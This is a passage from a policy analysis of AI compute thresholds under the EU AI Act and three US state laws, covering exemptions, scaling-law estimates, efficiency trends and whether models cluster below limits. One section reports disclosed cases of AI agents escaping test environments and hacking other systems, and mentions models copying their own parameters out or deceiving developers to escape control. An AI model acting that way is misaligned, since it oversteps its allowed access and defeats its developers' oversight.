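The Commission can also designate a model below the line as a systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The criteria include the number of users, how easily the model scales and its access to tools, according to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024). A developer that stays under 10²⁵ could therefore still have its model designated if it wins tens of millions of users. The developer can ask for a reassessment six months after designation, but only with new reasons.

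This power addresses a weakness of anti-avoidance law, which is hard to apply to a product that really is smaller. The Commission only has to show that the model has abilities or an impact equivalent to those of the most advanced models, not that the developer was trying to avoid the rule.

Article 51 of the Act also lets the Commission raise or lower the threshold, or add others, through a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects. The law firm Pinsent Masons describes this as a duty to update the threshold when necessary.

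The Commission had not changed the threshold by the summer of 2026. Its *Article 51*, based on the consolidated law of 27 July 2026, still gives 10²⁵, although a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus had by then changed other parts of the Act. It is unclear whether the Commission has designated any model below the threshold. Its power to fine providers is only four months old, so a lack of cases would be weak evidence of how it will use designation.

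American officials have less power to change the threshold. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, but it can only recommend changes to the legislature. It must favour definitions that a developer can apply before training and that outsiders can verify. SB 1047 would have created a state body to set the compute threshold from 2027. New York's regulator can write rules and consider additional reporting requirements, but the act gives it no express power to change the threshold. In Illinois, the responsible agency will recommend updates in an annual report from 2029.

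A fixed American threshold will probably cover more companies each year. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites projections of about 30 models above 10²⁶ operations by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The revenue test will exempt small developers from the heavier duties, but the compute threshold may eventually stop separating the most advanced models from the rest.

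### Open models and internal use

The AI Act places fewer requirements on providers of models that anyone can download, use and change under a free and open-source licence. These providers don't have to prepare technical documentation for the authorities or other companies, and those based outside the EU don't need a representative there. All of them still need a copyright policy and a summary of the training data.

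The Commission defines this exemption narrowly. A model doesn't qualify if its licence allows only research or requires special permission once a product reaches a certain number of users. It also doesn't qualify if people can use it only on the provider's own website and have to pay or see advertisements there.

The exemption ends if the model poses systemic risk, so an open-source developer that reaches 10²⁵ takes on the systemic-risk duties and the ordinary paperwork at the same time. A closed developer adds only the systemic-risk duties because it was already doing the paperwork. The three state laws have no exemption for open models.

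Unreleased models are harder to regulate under the European rules, because most duties fall on a provider that places a model on the market. The Commission also treats a model used internally as placed on the market if that use is essential to a product or service for others, or affects the rights of people in the EU. A parent model used to train a commercial chatbot might qualify, while one that only helps the company's own researchers might not. Ansari (2026) writes in *Beyond Training* that the Act applies to AI systems used internally, with narrow exceptions, but that nobody has worked out in detail how the duties should work for them.

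The laws in California, New York and Illinois are clearer on this point. They apply to a developer once it starts training a frontier model, and they require a large developer's framework to cover the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's controls. The public transparency report is the only requirement that begins when the model is released.

### The research exemption and the escaped agents

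New York exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state when they do academic research. This has some value because a large university can easily have revenue above $500 million, although few could afford to train a frontier model. The AI Act's exception depends on the activity instead. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping "before they are placed on the market".

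The scope of that research exemption is now in dispute. OpenAI and Anthropic have both disclosed that AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, got out of test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the exemption puts such testing beyond the law's reach. By mid-October 2026 the Commission had asked both companies how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*. In December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

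The lawyers' argument is strongest for a model that has never been released. It is much weaker if the company was already selling an earlier version from the same training run, because the Commission would treat both versions as one model already on the market. A developer may also have to notify the Commission before training is complete, which suggests that some duties start well before release. The Commission also lists, among the serious incidents that providers must report, cyberattacks related to a model and cases where a model copies its own parameters to an outside location.

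The question remains open because the guidelines aren't binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative reading. If the lawyers are right, the exemption covers a period after training has given a model its abilities but before the developer has finished adding safeguards, when the model may be at its most dangerous.

The argument about release does not arise under the state laws, but they define incidents narrowly. A critical safety incident generally involves death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. The acts define a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A break-in with less serious results would count only if the model had deceived its developer to escape control, in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. Even then, it would not count if it happened in a test the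 developer had designed to provoke that behaviour.

### Regulating large developers instead

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan instead propose putting duties on the companies that spend the most on AI research and development, whatever the size of any one model. Many of the risks depend on how a company works as a whole, such as how well it guards its secrets and what it does with unreleased models. A law about companies would also need less revision when developers find ways to get more from the same training compute.

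This approach replaces one cut-off with another that companies would find harder to stay under. A business with revenue of $520 million would have to turn away $20 million in sales to escape the state laws' heavier duties, which might cost it $4 million. It could split in two, but the acts add affiliates' revenue together. In the notch model, a company's size has a high k, as does access to public investors, which the US Treasury chose as its line between corporations and partnerships.

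The choice of measure still matters. A start-up could raise $5 billion and train a model with 10²⁷ operations before it had any customers. With almost no revenue, it would escape the penalties and the safety framework in all three states. A test based on spending would cover it, but would also give companies a reason to label research spending as something else or let a partner pay for the research, so the law would need careful accounting definitions.

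The three states' laws already combine the two approaches. They use compute to identify frontier companies and revenue to judge which of those can afford the heavier duties, most of which concern the company's general conduct. Large developers therefore have little reason to shrink a particular model, but well-funded start-ups with low revenue escape the heavier duties.

### The dispute over compute as a first filter

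Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, argued in 2024 that compute thresholds are shortsighted. According to Ansari's summary, she argues that the relationship between training compute and risk is unstable, that more compute doesn't always mean more risk, and that the thresholds don't account for what developers can do with extra computation after training. Sandra Wachter, a legal scholar at Oxford, made a related criticism of the AI Act in *Limitations and Loopholes in the EU AI Act and AI Liability Directives* (2024). She argued that a model's training compute doesn't by itself show how risky it is, and that smaller models can do many of the same kinds of harm.

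Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker misjudges what the thresholds are for. They want compute used only as a first filter, and they think most AI rules should not depend on it at all. Tests of a model's abilities would measure risk better, but nobody can run them before the model exists or know before its release how many users it will have. They would allow precautionary safeguards above a compute line if the developer could drop them once testing showed they were unnecessary.

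That answers much of the criticism of a notification rule. It is a weaker defence of the AI Act, which requires developers whose models cross the threshold to reduce risk and secure the model as well as report it. Heim and Koessler consider the Act largely consistent with their advice, and the right to contest the classification supports that view. But their reply does little to address dangerous models below the threshold. To cover those models, the EU depends on the Commission's willingness to designate them, and the American states have no equivalent power.

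Heim and Koessler also disagree with the laws about what to count. They would leave out fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, because researchers had established the link between compute and performance only for the main training run. They also argued that later training was too small to matter and too frequent to measure each time. The second argument is weaker now, because developers use far more compute for reinforcement learning than they did in 2024. If it were left out, they could easily move compute from the main training run to reinforcement learning, where it wouldn't count.

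Hooker warns that thresholds will become obsolete. Moving the number makes this harder to fix, because Heim and Koessler see reasons to move it in either direction. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, while cheaper chips and any evidence that models near the line are fairly harmless are reasons to raise it. Heim and Koessler suggest adding other measures instead, such as ability tests to catch the most capable models and user numbers to catch the most widely used.

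Ansari takes a middle position, arguing that compute thresholds are useful for screening models but not enough to govern them. He points out that neither the EU threshold nor the revoked American order covers inference compute. This is true of what triggers the rules, but less true of the duties that follow. Once a model is above 10²⁵ FLOP, its European provider has to keep assessing its risks for as long as it is in use, including any that come from more inference compute or better tools. If a model below the threshold gains the same abilities from extra inference compute, its provider has no such duty unless the Commission intervenes.

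## Experiments on how much capability fits under a compute limit

A developer who cuts a training run's compute by 10 per cent to stay under a limit loses a little capability, equal to roughly two weeks of progress at the frontier. Other techniques can also make up for larger cuts, although researchers have seldom set out to measure how much of the loss they recover. Better methods keep lowering the compute needed for a given capability, so capabilities that once required far more compute than the limit eventually require less, even if nobody is trying to avoid the rule.

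### What a 10 per cent cut does to prediction error

Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 language models to find the best use of a fixed compute budget. They fitted a formula to each model's loss, its average error in predicting the next token:

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the irreducible loss, which remains because nobody can predict text perfectly. The other two terms make up the reducible loss, and they shrink as the model or its training data grows.

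Training compute C is about 6 × N × D, so a developer with a fixed budget has to trade parameters against data. At the best mix, moving a little compute from one to the other gains exactly as much as it loses, which happens when αA/N^α = βB/D^β. The two terms therefore stay in a fixed ratio as the budget grows, and both shrink at the same rate:

reducible loss ∝ C^(−αβ/(α+β))

The original fit had α = 0.3392 and β = 0.2849, so reducible loss scales with compute to the power of about −0.155. Since 0.9^(−0.155) is 1.016, training with 10 per cent less compute raises the reducible loss by about 1.6 per cent.

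Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the data points from a chart and got a different answer. Hoffmann's team confirmed that the original fitting software had stopped too early. The corrected power is about −0.178, so the same cut makes performance 1.9 per cent worse. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) finds that the formula fits rather poorly, but gets a power of −0.16 with a more flexible method, so the range of estimates is fairly narrow.

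All these fits come from models much smaller than the ones the laws cover. If the corrected fit still holds at 10²⁵ operations, the reducible part of the loss is about 5 per cent of the total, and a 10 per cent cut in compute raises the total loss by less than 0.1 per cent.

### From prediction error to ability

Loss is an average over every kind of text, so a small rise could hide a large drop in one rare skill. Benchmark scores don't track loss closely. If a model is far too weak or far too strong for a test, it scores near zero or near 100 per cent, and a modest cut in compute hardly changes the score. Between those extremes, the same cut may lower the score a good deal. Neither loss nor benchmark scores measure how much harm someone could do with the model.

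Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models on one scale of ability, using 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks. For families of Llama models that Meta had trained with the same methods but different amounts of compute, they modelled ability as rising linearly with the logarithm of compute. On their average slope, 10 per cent less compute lowers a model's score by about 0.018 points. The best models have been gaining 0.55 points a year, so this drop is equivalent to about 12 days of progress.

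| Training compute | Rise in reducible loss, original fit | Rise in reducible loss, corrected fit | Equivalent delay at the frontier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% less | 1.6% | 1.9% | 12 days |
| Half | 11% | 13% | 2.5 months |
| One tenth | 43% | 51% | 8 months |

The slope is estimated from only twelve models, and it varies enough between families that the 12 days could be 8 or 14. Even so, the pattern fits the notch model, in which a developer gives up little capability by trimming compute slightly but much more by cutting it deeply. The developer also saves the money it would have spent on the extra compute.

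### Four things a compute count can miss

The table assumes that the developer changes only the amount of compute. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, examine four techniques that break this assumption and propose how laws should count each one. They wrote while the American executive order was still in force.

| Technique | Estimated effect | Proposed accounting |
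| --- | --- | --- |
| Fine-tuning: further training of a finished model | A detectable gain at about 14.4% of the original compute | Count it once it exceeds 15% |
| Reuse: an existing model helps to train a new one | Up to about 10 times less compute | Lower the limit tenfold, or cover every model whose teacher is above the limit |
| Expansion: adding untrained parameters to a trained model | 20–76% less compute | Halve the limit, or cut it to a fifth to be cautious |
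| Inference: more computation for each answer | 100 to 1,000 times more can replace about 100 times more training | Add the equivalent training compute to the total |

Pistillo and Villalobos took these figures from other researchers' experiments and acknowledge that those experiments were not designed to measure savings. The figures can help decide what a law should count, but they are too rough to use as exchange rates.

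### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

The 15 per cent line is meant to separate routine adjustments from a second round of training. Fine-tuning is very common because it usually takes little compute. By the end of 2024, the model-sharing site Hugging Face listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Llama alone, too many for any regulator to track. Pistillo and Villalobos therefore looked for the smallest amount of extra training that would produce a detectable improvement. They estimated the random variation in loss at about 1 per cent, counted a 2 per cent fall as detectable, and calculated that achieving it takes 14.4 per cent more compute.

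Their calculation applies the power law to the whole loss, although the law holds only for the reducible part. On the corrected fit, to lower its whole loss by 2 per cent, a developer with a 10²⁵ model would need about 18 times the compute, not 14.4 per cent more. The 15 per cent line is easier to defend as a way of sparing small projects than as the point where new abilities appear.

A small amount of reinforcement learning can greatly improve a model. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* (2025), written with members of Google DeepMind's policy team, compares two OpenAI models. GPT-4o scored 48 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science. Its successor o1, which OpenAI had trained to reason at length before answering, scored 77 per cent. On hard mathematics problems, the score rose from 50 to 95 per cent. Epoch AI believes that o1 started from GPT-4o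 and that the extra training probably took less than a tenth of the original compute, so a 15 per cent exemption would have exempted o1.

Some of that improvement came from o1's longer answers, which use more inference compute. But the training made the long answers useful, and Epoch AI thinks spending the same compute on ordinary training would hardly have changed the scores.

DeepSeek's R1-Zero went from 10 to 71 per cent on a mathematics competition after reinforcement learning that took about a fifth of the original training compute. A law that simply adds up all training compute would count this reinforcement learning the same as ordinary training, so the model's total would rise by only 20 per cent. On the corrected Chinchilla fit, 20 per cent more ordinary training lowers the reducible loss by about 3 per cent.

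In 2025 the compute used for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months, while compute for the main training run was growing four- to fivefold a year. If reasoning training starts at a tenth of the main run's compute, one more tenfold increase makes the two equal. After that, it can't keep growing at this rate unless total compute grows just as fast. Developers publish too little about reasoning training to work out a reliable exchange rate between the two kinds of compute.

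### Distillation and other kinds of reuse

Distillation trains a smaller "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher". Pistillo and Villalobos base their tenfold figure largely on size, because students can be up to about ten times smaller than their teachers. *RAPID* (2026), a paper on making distillation more efficient, cites earlier work with teacher-to-student size ratios from 1.6 to 10, so tenfold is the top of the usual range.

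Size is a poor guide to the compute saved, though, and a tenfold saving is neither the maximum nor typical. DistilBERT, an early example, had 40 per cent fewer parameters than its teacher and kept 97 per cent of its performance, but took only about 3 per cent of the teacher's training compute, a saving of more than thirtyfold. In the later MiniLLM experiments, the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60 per cent less compute, a 2.5-fold saving.

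The other evidence on reuse comes from reinforcement learning agents, not language models. In one method, a new agent that learned from expert agents matched one trained from scratch in 9.58 times fewer steps. In another, reuse cut compute by a factor of 10 to 15 when the goal was to match the old agent, but only by a factor of 2 to 5 when it was to beat it.

Copying an ability thus takes much less compute than going beyond it. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) makes a similar point about language models. If nobody has trained a model with more than 10²⁵ operations, distillation can reduce the compute needed for existing abilities, but it doesn't provide the abilities that a larger run would bring. Someone still has to train a powerful teacher model. The law covers that developer if the teacher is above the limit and no exemption applies, but it may not cover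 the developer of a student model trained below the limit.

In the earlier example on European counting, the 500-billion-parameter teacher took 4.5 × 10²⁵ operations, while its student's official total was 7.1 × 10²⁴. Either of Pistillo and Villalobos's remedies would cover the student. But a rule based on the teacher would also cover a tiny phone model that had learned only a little from it, and lowering the limit tenfold would treat a student of a mediocre teacher the same as a student of the best one.

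The teacher's computation is also awkward to count when several students share it. *Apertus LLM Family Expansion via Distillation and Quantization* (2026) describes running the teacher once over about 1.7 trillion tokens and using its stored predictions to train several smaller models. If the teacher had 70 billion parameters and one of the students had 4 billion, producing the predictions would take about 2.4 × 10²³ operations, six times as many as training that student. A law that counted the full amount toward every student's total would count the same operations several times. If the law divided the amount among the students instead, a developer could lower each model's total by training more of them.

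Developers have also begun to combine techniques. In *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter model learned from an 8-billion-parameter teacher during reinforcement learning. Each update needed only slightly more computation than reinforcement learning alone. The student also learned the teacher's shorter style of reasoning, so each step took less time after an early stage. A law with one discount for fine-tuning and another for reuse would have to specify which applies to this combination.

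### Model expansion

With expansion, a developer trains a small model, then adds parameters and continues training, so the larger model does not start from scratch. In one experiment, models grown this way needed about half the compute to match ordinary ones, and training the small model took 1 per cent of the total.

The 76 per cent saving at the top of Pistillo and Villalobos's range comes from an image-recognition model. The savings for two language models in the same experiments were 39 and 60 per cent. Those models were tiny by current standards, and nobody knows whether the savings persist at 10²⁵ operations. If the saving were a third, halving the limit would be too strict, since a model grown with 5 × 10²⁴ operations would only match an ordinary one trained with 7.5 × 10²⁴.

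Laws that add up all training compute already count what is used both before and after a model is expanded. They don't account for the compute that expansion saves, or for the similar savings from a better optimiser or cleaner data, so it is hard to see why expansion alone should have its own limit.

### Inference compute

A developer or user can get better answers from the same model by letting it reason for longer, or by having it try a problem many times and picking the best attempt. On one mathematics benchmark, ten times as many attempts improved results about as much as five times more training compute. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that for most tasks the benefit levels off once extra inference matches about a hundredfold increase in training compute. In mathematics and coding, however, 100,000 to a million times more inference can replace 1,000 to 10,000 times more training compute,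 probably because a computer can often check which attempt is right.

Under their proposal, a model trained with 10²⁴ operations but run with a thousand times the usual inference compute would count as a 10²⁶ model. They doubt that many developers would do this, because it makes every answer more expensive.

A rough calculation suggests that using far more computation per answer would be expensive for mass-market products. A model with 70 billion parameters needs about 1.4 × 10¹⁴ operations to write 1,000 tokens. An H100 chip running at half its peak speed would need nearly five minutes to do a thousand times as many, which would cost about 16 cents at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. For a company that answers a million questions a day, the daily bill would rise from about $160 to $160,000. But 16 cents would hardly matter to someone who wants a single very good answer to a dangerous question.

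Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the price per token at a given level of performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025.

Adding inference to a training limit raises a practical problem, since the developer knows how much compute went into training but not how other people will run the model. Ansari therefore looks for controls on running models, and in September 2026 rated twenty ways to monitor or verify their use or to enforce rules on it. For fifteen of them, at least one major provider already uses the underlying technology, though not always in a form that would satisfy a regulator or withstand an opponent. None would be adequate against a capable state that ran the models itself. (Ansari assigned the ratings alone. A second rater checked seven and agreed exactly on five.)

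The ratings assume that a commercial provider runs the model. When people run a downloaded model on their own machines, there may be no provider to keep records or refuse a request, and a user can remove any controls inside the model by fine-tuning it. Recording each request also intrudes much more on users' privacy than recording a training run does.

### The yearly fall in compute for a given ability

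These techniques are part of a wider trend. An earlier study by Anson Ho and colleagues (2024) covered 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), it found that the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months (95 per cent interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), which means it fell by a factor of about 2.7 a year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rounds this to a factor of three. At that rate, a model that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 would need about 1,000 in 2024.

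Ho and colleagues got a higher figure in 2025 using their common scale of ability. They used the Llama families to estimate how much ability extra compute adds, subtracted that from the progress of the best models, and attributed the rest to better methods. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given ability fell sixfold each year, but results from different Llama families ranged from no fall to a fiftyfold fall. They left out distilled models because the official compute figure doesn't include the teacher model's compute.

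The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the model that reached each level of ability with the least compute. The median reduction in compute across levels is about 16-fold a year, but the weighted average is far higher. After reviewing these estimates, Epoch AI guesses tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent range of 2 to 50. The last column of the table applies each rate for two years.

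| Estimate | Yearly fall | Compute needed after two years for an ability that first took 10²⁵ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2024 study of 231 models | 2.7 times | 1.4 × 10²⁴ |
| Ho and colleagues | 6 times | 2.8 × 10²³ |
| Epoch AI | 10 times | 10²³ |
| MIRI | 60 times | 2.8 × 10²¹ |

The answers differ by a factor of about 500. At Epoch AI's rate, an ability that once required enough compute to reach the European systemic-risk threshold would, two years later, require only enough to reach the lower threshold for general-purpose models.

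A single yearly rate may also be the wrong way to describe the trend. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, retrained small models with older components to measure each improvement's contribution. Together, the improvements they tested reduced the compute needed by a factor of less than 10. Adding estimates for other innovations brought the total to less than 100, while the 2024 study implied a factor of 22,000 over the same period.

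Most of the difference seems to depend on scale. The Transformer, the design behind current language models, beats its predecessor by more as compute grows. In experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, its advantage rose from about 8-fold to 29-fold as the performance target rose. Large developers near a legal limit may therefore have gained far more from better methods than those with only a few chips. But the researchers extrapolated from very small training runs to ones about 100,000 times larger, so the size of the effect at the frontier is uncertain.

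Better training data probably accounts for much of the progress too, and some of that data comes from larger models. If a law doesn't count the larger model's compute toward the smaller model's total, the compute needed to reach a given capability appears to fall faster than it really does.

### Progress that needs no rule

Developers adopted distillation, reuse and expansion to save money, before any law set a compute limit for AI models. Meta distilled its smaller Llama 4 models from a larger one, and smaller models are faster and cheaper to run. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI focused on later training of a smaller model.

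Developers also give up training efficiency for reasons unrelated to regulation. Hoffmann and colleagues found that the best mix is about 20 tokens per parameter, but *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, notes that this is best only for minimising loss on a fixed training budget. Many developers train a smaller model on far more data so that it costs less to run. The model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens has about 214 tokens per parameter. On the corrected fit, its developer could have used the best mix to reach the same loss with about 40 per cent less compute, a much bigger difference than a 10 per cent trim.

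So a developer's use of one of these techniques is not evidence that it was avoiding a rule. A limit may add to the incentive, but for small cuts in compute, the general improvement in methods matters more. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold each year, better methods make up for a 10 per cent cut in about three weeks.

### Why a fixed line catches different models over time

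Suppose a law with a limit of 10²⁵ operations comes into force when building a model with a certain dangerous ability takes 4 × 10²⁵, four times the limit. If the compute needed falls sixfold a year, developers can build such a model below the limit after about nine months. If it falls 2.7-fold a year, they can do so after about 17 months.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that training compute for the largest models grows about fivefold a year. At that rate, the largest runs would use 25 times as much compute after two years, and many more developers would be above 10²⁵ operations. But if the compute needed for a given capability fell sixfold a year, a developer just below that line could build a model as capable as one that had needed 3.6 × 10²⁶ operations two years earlier.

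*The Closing Window* (2026) argues that a limit meant to stop dangerous training must come down as methods improve. A limit of 10²⁵ lowered sixfold a year would reach 2.8 × 10²³ after two years. Hundreds of models were already above 10²³ at the end of 2024, most of them far from dangerous, so the regulator would need some other test to pick out the few that mattered. If the trend continued long enough, one consumer chip could train a dangerous model, and a compute limit would no longer be enforceable.

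Epoch AI, like Heim and Koessler, still considers compute useful as a first filter, partly because the strongest new abilities will probably keep appearing first in the models trained with the most compute. This argument best supports a threshold that rises as frontier models use more compute. Such a threshold would still miss older abilities once they could be achieved with less compute, as a fixed threshold also would.

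## Whether AI models cluster below the compute limits

Public estimates of training compute show no clear cluster of models just below 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ operations, and no clear gap just above 10²⁵. But either pattern could easily exist without showing up in these estimates, because most have margins of error wider than the gap the notch model predicts, and the most detailed public table dates from mid-2025, before the European duties began.

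### How many models are above each line

In that table, Epoch AI lists 33 publicly disclosed models that it believes took at least 10²⁵ operations to train. It gives a compute figure for 25 of them. It infers that the other eight, including OpenAI's o1 and Google's video generator Veo 3, probably exceeded that threshold, based on the model's performance and the developer's supply of chips.

| Estimated training compute | Models | Estimates that Epoch AI calls high-precision |
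| --- | --- | --- |
| 1–2 × 10²⁵ | 9 | 4 |
| 2–4 × 10²⁵ | 10 | 3 |
| 4 × 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ | 4 | 1 |
| Above 10²⁶ | 2 | 1 |
| Above 10²⁵, no figure given | 8 | 0 |

The two models above 10²⁶ are xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10²⁶, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at 1.5 × 10²⁶. The Opus 4 figure is speculative. Epoch AI gives a range of 5 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶ in its notes, so the model may be below the American threshold.

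Both counts should have grown a lot since then. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects 30 models above 10²⁶ by the start of 2027, with a low scenario of 10 and a high one of 80. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts 103 to 306 models above 10²⁵ by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 above 10²⁶.

Epoch AI's summary for 2026 still lists Grok 4, from July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Frontier training compute has been growing fast, so developers have probably trained larger models since then without publishing enough for anyone to estimate the compute used.

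### Either side of the lines

Epoch AI's table lists nine models between 1 and 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and six of them are at 1.2 × 10²⁵ or less: Inflection-2, Inflection-2.5, Mistral Large, Aramco's Metabrain, Huawei's Pangu Ultra and Zhipu's GLM-4. In the worked example of a notch, that range is empty because developers shrink any model planned at up to 22 per cent above the line.

Part of this crowding comes from how Epoch AI made its estimates. It placed one of the six models, Inflection-2.5, at the line by assumption. Inflection AI reported that the model took 40 per cent of GPT-4's compute, which would be 8.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP on Epoch AI's figure for GPT-4, below the line. Epoch AI raised the estimate to 10²⁵, the total the company had announced for Inflection-2, because Inflection-2.5 outperformed that model.

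The record below 10²⁵ operations is less complete, because Epoch AI was looking for models above that line. Its notes name four models that seem to be below the line but within a factor of two of it. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B took 7.9 × 10²⁴ operations. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (Gupta, Walker and colleagues, 2024) lists Meta's Llama 3 70B at 6.3 × 10²⁴. Epoch AI says only that the language model Yi Lightning and Meta's video generator Movie Gen are just under the line.

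Epoch AI also counts 22 models that it believes are below 10²⁵ but can't rule out are above it. If most of them were just below, there would be about twice as many models just under the line as just over it, which might suggest bunching. There would be no such sign of bunching if most were far below.

Four estimates fall within a factor of two below the 10²⁶ line, and one falls within a factor of two above it. No estimate falls between GPT-4.5, at 6.4 × 10²⁵, and Claude Opus 4. The usual sparsity of models at the top of the range could explain this gap, since these were among the largest models anyone had trained as of mid-2025.

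A single search of the main preprint archive for AI research found no study that tests whether models cluster just below either compute limit, though it could have missed one.

### How wrong the estimates can be

When a developer publishes a model's parameter count and number of training tokens, anyone can estimate its training compute fairly closely. Gupta and colleagues noted in 2024 that most well-known commercial models came without these figures. For many of these models, Epoch AI estimates compute from test scores, using a curve fitted to models whose compute is known.

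To check the method, Epoch AI applied it to models whose true compute it knew. The estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. Two of the test models had true totals between 5 × 10²⁴ and 10²⁵, and the method put both above 10²⁵. The estimate for Qwen-2.5 72B was 1.5 × 10²⁵, nearly double its true total, and the estimate for a model with a true total of 6.3 × 10²⁴ was 2 × 10²⁵.

This kind of error would hide the developers a researcher wants to find. Suppose a company trims a training run to stay under the compute limit and makes up the lost performance with better data. Its model would score like one trained with more compute, so the method would overestimate its compute and place it above the limit.

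Epoch AI labels each record in its wider database by its likely error. "Confident" figures are accurate within a factor of 3, "likely" ones within a factor of 10 and "speculative" ones within a factor of 30. Even with a "confident" estimate of 10²⁵ FLOP, the true figure could be anywhere from about 3.3 × 10²⁴ to 3 × 10²⁵.

Secondary tables add further mistakes. Gupta and colleagues list Gemini 1.5 at 5 × 10²⁵, while Epoch AI lists Gemini 1.5 Pro at 1.6 × 10²⁵ and the earlier Gemini 1.0 Ultra at 5 × 10²⁵. Gupta and colleagues may have given Gemini 1.5 the figure for Gemini 1.0 Ultra.

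### Mistral, Meta and DeepSeek

Mistral, a French company, is the only European developer in Epoch AI's table. Epoch AI estimates that Mistral Large is 10 per cent above the line, based on the known cost of training and a cloud company's rental prices. A slightly higher rental price would put the model below the line. In July 2024, after the EU had adopted the AI Act, Mistral released Mistral Large 2, at an estimated 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A company trying to avoid the threshold would be unlikely to double its compute, but Mistral had probably planned the model before the Act was final, and the duties were still a year away. Budget and access to chips are enough to explain why a start-up's first large model was near 10²⁵ FLOP.

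Meta has trained models on both sides of the line. Llama 3 70B is about a third below it, but Llama 3.1 405B, from the same family, took 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, six times as much. Meta was therefore willing to go well above the threshold for its best model. The smaller model has an obvious commercial purpose, since it costs far less to run and many more people have the hardware for it. Movie Gen is more suspicious because it is so close to the line. But Epoch AI thinks most other video generators of its time also took less than 10²⁵ operations, so Movie Gen was already large for its type.

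Two estimates put the training compute of DeepSeek's V3 well under the line. Training took 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, which at half their peak speed comes to 5 × 10²⁴ operations. DeepSeek also reported that V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives 3.3 × 10²⁴. Both totals remain well under the line after adding a fifth for the reinforcement learning behind R1-Zero, which DeepSeek built on V3.

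DeepSeek was short of advanced chips, and reaching 10²⁵ FLOP on the ones it used would have taken between 16 and 25 weeks instead of eight. V3 is also cheap to serve because it uses few parameters for each token, and the company had put a lot of work into efficient training. These three reasons are enough to explain the model's size without the threshold.

### Successors that took less compute

OpenAI's GPT-5 took less compute to train than GPT-4.5 and came out in August 2025, the month the European duties began, but avoiding those duties seems an unlikely reason for the reduction. OpenAI would have had to cut GPT-4.5's compute by a factor of more than six to get below 10²⁵, and it would have gained little by doing so because it already had other models above the line. Epoch AI described a shift to more later training on a smaller base model, which suits a company that has to answer questions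 for hundreds of millions of people.

Epoch AI estimates that Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro took about a third as much compute as Gemini 1.0 Ultra, but puts both above 10²⁵ FLOP. Inflection-2.5 is the only successor in the table that may have fallen below the threshold. The cut was about 16 per cent by the company's account, a reduction of the size the notch model predicts. However, Inflection-2.5 came out in March 2024, 17 months before the duties applied, and a small company with improving methods had good reason to use less compute.

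Large developers were also learning more from small experiments. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Sholto Douglas, who works on reinforcement learning at Anthropic, on the need to be sure a method works before paying for a long training run. Grok 4 shows the risk of relying on scale. According to Transformer, xAI trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, but Grok 4 was not markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4.

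xAI released Grok-3 in February 2025, weeks after the American executive order ended, but it does not seem to have waited for the order to end before training the model. A run of Grok-3's size would take about 15 weeks on 100,000 H100s at half their peak speed. Unless xAI used many more chips, it did much of the training while the order was in force.

### What developers and regulators have disclosed

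A developer's statement that it had sized or split a model because of a threshold would be more direct evidence than any estimate. Companies sometimes explain a model's size or absence, but for other reasons. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was discussing cost and distillation when he wrote that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars and that no larger model was involved in training it. In July 2024 Meta said it would not release its next multimodal Llama models in the EU because the rules there were unpredictable, but its complaint was about data-protection law. The lack of a statement about thresholds is weak evidence that developers don't respond to them, because a company that had trimmed a model to escape safety duties would have little to gain from announcing it.

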